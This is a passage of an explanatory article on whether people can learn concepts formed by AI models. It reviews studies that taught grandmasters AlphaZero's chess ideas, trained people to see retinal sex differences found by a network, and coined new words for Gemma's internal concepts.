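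A colour-blind man in such an experiment would be in a position rather like Mary's. He already knows that strawberries are red and leaves are green, and he uses both words every day. Ng suggests testing whether he would need three colours of light to match any other, as people with ordinary colour vision do, whether a red apple would stand out to him in a tree, and whether he would find it natural to put orange between red and yellow. If he passed all these tests without being taught, he would have a new percept and be well on the way to a perceptual concept of something he had talked about for years.

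The group also hopes to give people with ordinary vision a fourth type of signal. A few people already have four types of cone, and some of them can see differences between colours that look identical to everyone else. If the laser gave other people this ability, they would have to learn to recognise colours that they had no names for and that nobody could have described to them except in general terms. That would be a much better test of the sceptic's claim about what users can already think about than the experiments with cups, letters and compass directions have been.

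## What follows for understanding concepts formed by AI models?

Understanding an AI model can be rather like learning to recognise a colour that has no name. Training adjusts a neural network's internal settings until the network performs its task well, and the network may come to sort its data by features for which people have no word. Each feature is a pattern in the numbers the network computes, and it appears for some inputs but not others.

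Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that scientists should try to learn from such models, which now outperform people at several scientific and engineering tasks. Other researchers want to understand a model's features so that they can check and control what it does.

Learning to use a sensory device is like learning an AI model's concepts in that adults must make sense of an unfamiliar code. This comparison is an inference from two separate lines of research, since the device experiments did not involve AI models. But two other experiments directly tested whether people can learn distinctions that a neural network has found.

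### How unfamiliar are a model's concepts?

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won, and players still discuss the move as a possible sign that the program recognised a pattern people had missed.

A related program, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. Even so, researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

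In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop shows that familiar concepts are harder to find in the deeper layers, but not that those layers contain other concepts a person could learn.

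### Teaching grandmasters to play like AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Their 2025 journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, explains how they found the concepts.

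Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rated as worse. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and looked for a direction along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ is its activity in a worse one, they looked for a list of weights $v$ that

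$$\text{minimises } \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t.$$

The term $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and making it small leaves most of them at zero. Suppose the network had only three units, with activity (4, 7, 2) in the preferred continuation and (4, 3, 2) in the worse one. Only the second unit differs, so the method should put all the weight there. (Weights of zero everywhere would also satisfy the inequality, so a working version has to exclude them, for instance by requiring a minimum difference.)

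Many directions found this way will be useless to a person, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another neural network, the student, play similar positions better, and if it seemed to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then turned chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept into puzzles.

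In one puzzle, White's strongest pieces are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

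In the human study, the grandmasters first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

These percentages would result if three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. In that case, the players improved by five, three, two and one puzzles. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all four rising would have been one in 16.

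The bigger weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no control condition for the grandmasters. Their scores could have risen because the second set of puzzles was easier. The players could also have learned something more general than a particular concept, such as that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong in these puzzles. The researchers did include a control for the student network, which did not benefit from examples chosen with a random direction. They could have done the same with people by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

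Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary, which seems right. The players' improvement on positions they had not studied is encouraging. Their comments also suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans, though a grandmaster may be able to make sense of almost any strong move after seeing it. A retest some weeks later would show whether the improvement lasted.

### Learning to see what a network found in the eye

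Neural networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what the visible differences were and whether people could learn to see them.

They trained a network on the task and then used it to make two kinds of picture. One highlighted the parts of a photograph that most influenced the network's answer. The other altered a photograph so that the network classified it as more male or more female. From these pictures they identified 14 possible differences, such as more prominent blood vessels in men's eyes. Nine of the 14 held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up in another 400. For example, men had more branches and junctions in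 their blood vessels, and a darker area around where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. On each of 100 trials, participants saw one male and one female eye and tried to pick the male one. They then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short illustrated presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Finally, they took another 100-trial test without feedback.

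| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The study had no untrained group, but this matters less than in the chess study. People who start at chance and get no feedback have little opportunity to learn which eyes are male, so taking the test twice is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The individual differences were small. Men's eyes had an average of 349 junctions and women's had 333, but both groups varied by about 55 around their average. If the counts follow a bell curve in both sexes, someone who could count every junction perfectly, and relied on nothing else, would choose correctly with probability

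$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.58,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the averages divided by the spread, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other four differences were smaller still. Since participants scored 66%, they probably combined several differences, or learned something from the practice pairs that nobody had put into words. It is also possible that the photographs in the test showed clearer differences than average.

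The participants did about as well as the network that inspired their training. Given one male and one female eye, that network would rate the male eye as more likely to be male 66% of the time on one set of photographs and 73% on another. An earlier network, trained on about 1.8 million images, did so 97% of the time, so it must have been using a great deal of information that nobody had taught these participants to see.

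People also may not have learned the network's own distinction. Delavari and colleagues used the pictures only as a source of ideas, and most of those ideas failed. The other five describe real differences between male and female eyes, but the network may have relied on others. The participants also already knew the difference between male and female, so they gained a new way of recognising a familiar concept.

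Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. The researchers compare this with an earlier study of sorting chicks by sex, a skill that professionals take years to develop. Beginners quickly matched the professionals once someone had identified a simple telltale feature and explained it. The hard part may therefore be finding the right feature, which other people can then learn quickly. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) describes the hope that the same method will reveal unknown signs of disease.

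### Inventing words for a model's concepts

A feature can be explained simply only if someone can put it into words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think that people will often need new words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a familiar label can mislead.

In 2017, researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the unit responds to.

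A good new word should also have the right level of detail. People would almost never have a use for a word that describes one exact pattern of activity in a network, and they would learn nothing from one that covers nearly everything. People could also combine the new word with words they already know, as English speakers do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

To show how this might work, Hewitt and colleagues added made-up words to the vocabulary of Google's language model Gemma. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers changed nothing in it except the numbers for the new words. They trained each new word on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, so that it came to mean whatever made the preferred kind more likely.

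Two of the words changed the model's behavior in ways people wanted. One made it much better at writing responses of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. When repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having named a randomly chosen target. Someone guessing at random would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the second word in the prompt, Gemma found the number much sooner.

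The researchers had Gemma rate its own responses and trained a third word to stand for whatever it rated highly, which was meant to teach people something about the model. When they asked for a response that was "extremely" good in the word's sense, Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for an extremely good one, and refused when they asked for the opposite. They had never trained the model on the opposite, so the word did combine with ordinary English.

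All three experiments tested whether the model could use the new words, not whether people could learn them. The researchers did learn from the third that Gemma tends to give refusals a low rating, but they could describe this in ordinary language.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may always be able to describe a new concept with old words, but point out that long descriptions are cumbersome. This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't establish their title's claim that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary.

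They also distinguish having a word for something from understanding it. A word for "whatever activates this unit" would be as uninformative as one for "whatever makes the ring buzz" in the ultraviolet example. To test whether someone had learned what the word meant, researchers could give her new responses and ask her to predict how Gemma would rate them.

### Does a researcher have what device users had?

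The experiments with sensory devices suggest several conditions that help people learn an unfamiliar code. Only some of these conditions hold for a researcher studying a model's features.

Device users could rely on familiar structure. A square is the same shape whether someone feels it or hears it through The vOICe, whereas people who learned arbitrary tones for shapes could not recognise new shapes. The grandmasters likewise saw AlphaZero's concepts on a chessboard, and the ophthalmologists saw blood vessels. Someone who studies a language model's feature by reading the passages that activate it can rely on the structure of language. But if she can't notice anything the passages have in common, she can only memorise them. The network's raw numbers would probably help even less. A display might help if it placed inputs close together when the network treats them as similar, since people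 are good at judging distance by eye.

The researcher's greatest advantage is her control over the input. Users of the vibrating chair learned to recognise shapes faster when they could move the camera. Similarly, the researcher can change one word in a sentence and see whether the feature disappears. She can also strengthen the feature inside the network and see how the output changes, whereas a belt wearer can turn around but can't change where north is. The grandmasters had much less control because they studied a fixed set of solutions in a limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest interactive teaching as an improvement.

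Feedback is also easy to provide. The whale in Negen's experiment surfaced after every answer, and a computer can show just as quickly whether a new sentence activates a feature. But the researcher benefits only if she predicts the result first. If she reads 20 examples, writes down a label and moves on, she gets no feedback and may see whatever she expected to find. Even accurate feedback is only about the network, so if a feature responds to a quirk in the training data, she will learn to recognise that quirk.

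The bandwidth of the senses is less of a problem for someone learning an AI model's concepts than for a blind person using a device, because she can look at a screen, which shows far more than 400 vibrators or a one-second sound. But networks are large. Schut and colleagues used 17,184 chess positions in one analysis to be sure of having more positions than any layer of AlphaZero had units. They dealt with the network's size by teaching one concept at a time through a few examples, much as Heyes's sonar aid signals only the nearest obstacle. A learner can cope with that, but she may miss how the concepts relate, just as EyeMusic's listeners can't hear that orange lies between red and yellow.

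These experiments fall furthest short on training time. The best users of The vOICe had an average of 73 hours of instruction, and belt wearers spent weeks with their signal, while participants in the retinal study had 15 minutes. A researcher might spend years studying networks but only a few minutes on each feature. A blind person's camera works the same way every day, but a new model may sort its data differently from the last one, so the researcher's practice may lose some of its value.

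On the other hand, a researcher studying a model can succeed without perceiving a feature directly. She can take an hour to decide whether it applies, whereas someone crossing a road with a device has to interpret its signals quickly and with little effort. Software could also show her when the feature is active, but that alone would leave her, like the belt wearer on the first morning, with a signal she hasn't yet learned to use.

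### Two ways to read the evidence

The device experiments give some reason for optimism, because adults learned to use even arbitrary codes, often within hours. People may also be able to learn a network's distinctions, given good examples and enough practice. Hewitt and colleagues similarly conclude from the chess study that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable".

A more cautious reading is that the devices used unfamiliar codes for familiar properties, such as shape and direction. A network's feature might not correspond to any property people could already think about, in which case the device experiments provide little evidence about whether people could learn it.

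The chess study doesn't clearly refute the cautious reading. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and they report that the concepts they found often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. Retreating a queen is an ordinary move, and people were surprised that it was the right one in that position. "Alien" seems too strong a word for this, but the study still goes further than most of the device experiments, because the grandmasters may have learned something new about when a plan works.

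The cautious reading fits the present evidence better, but even if it is right, people may be able to learn many of the concepts that models form. Most models learn from text, pictures or other data about a world that people already know, so many of their features may be unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. People have a good chance of learning those. They would have less chance of learning a feature that depends on thousands of tiny details at once, even if each detail were easy to see.

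Researchers could test this with features nobody has managed to describe. They could show one group examples that do and don't activate a feature, with feedback after each guess, and give a second group the same examples with the answers shuffled. Both groups would then classify new examples, and again a month later. If only the first group did well, they would have learned to recognise something they had no word for. The researchers could then ask the first group to predict what the model would do when the feature was strengthened, to see whether they could reason with the concept as well as recognise it.
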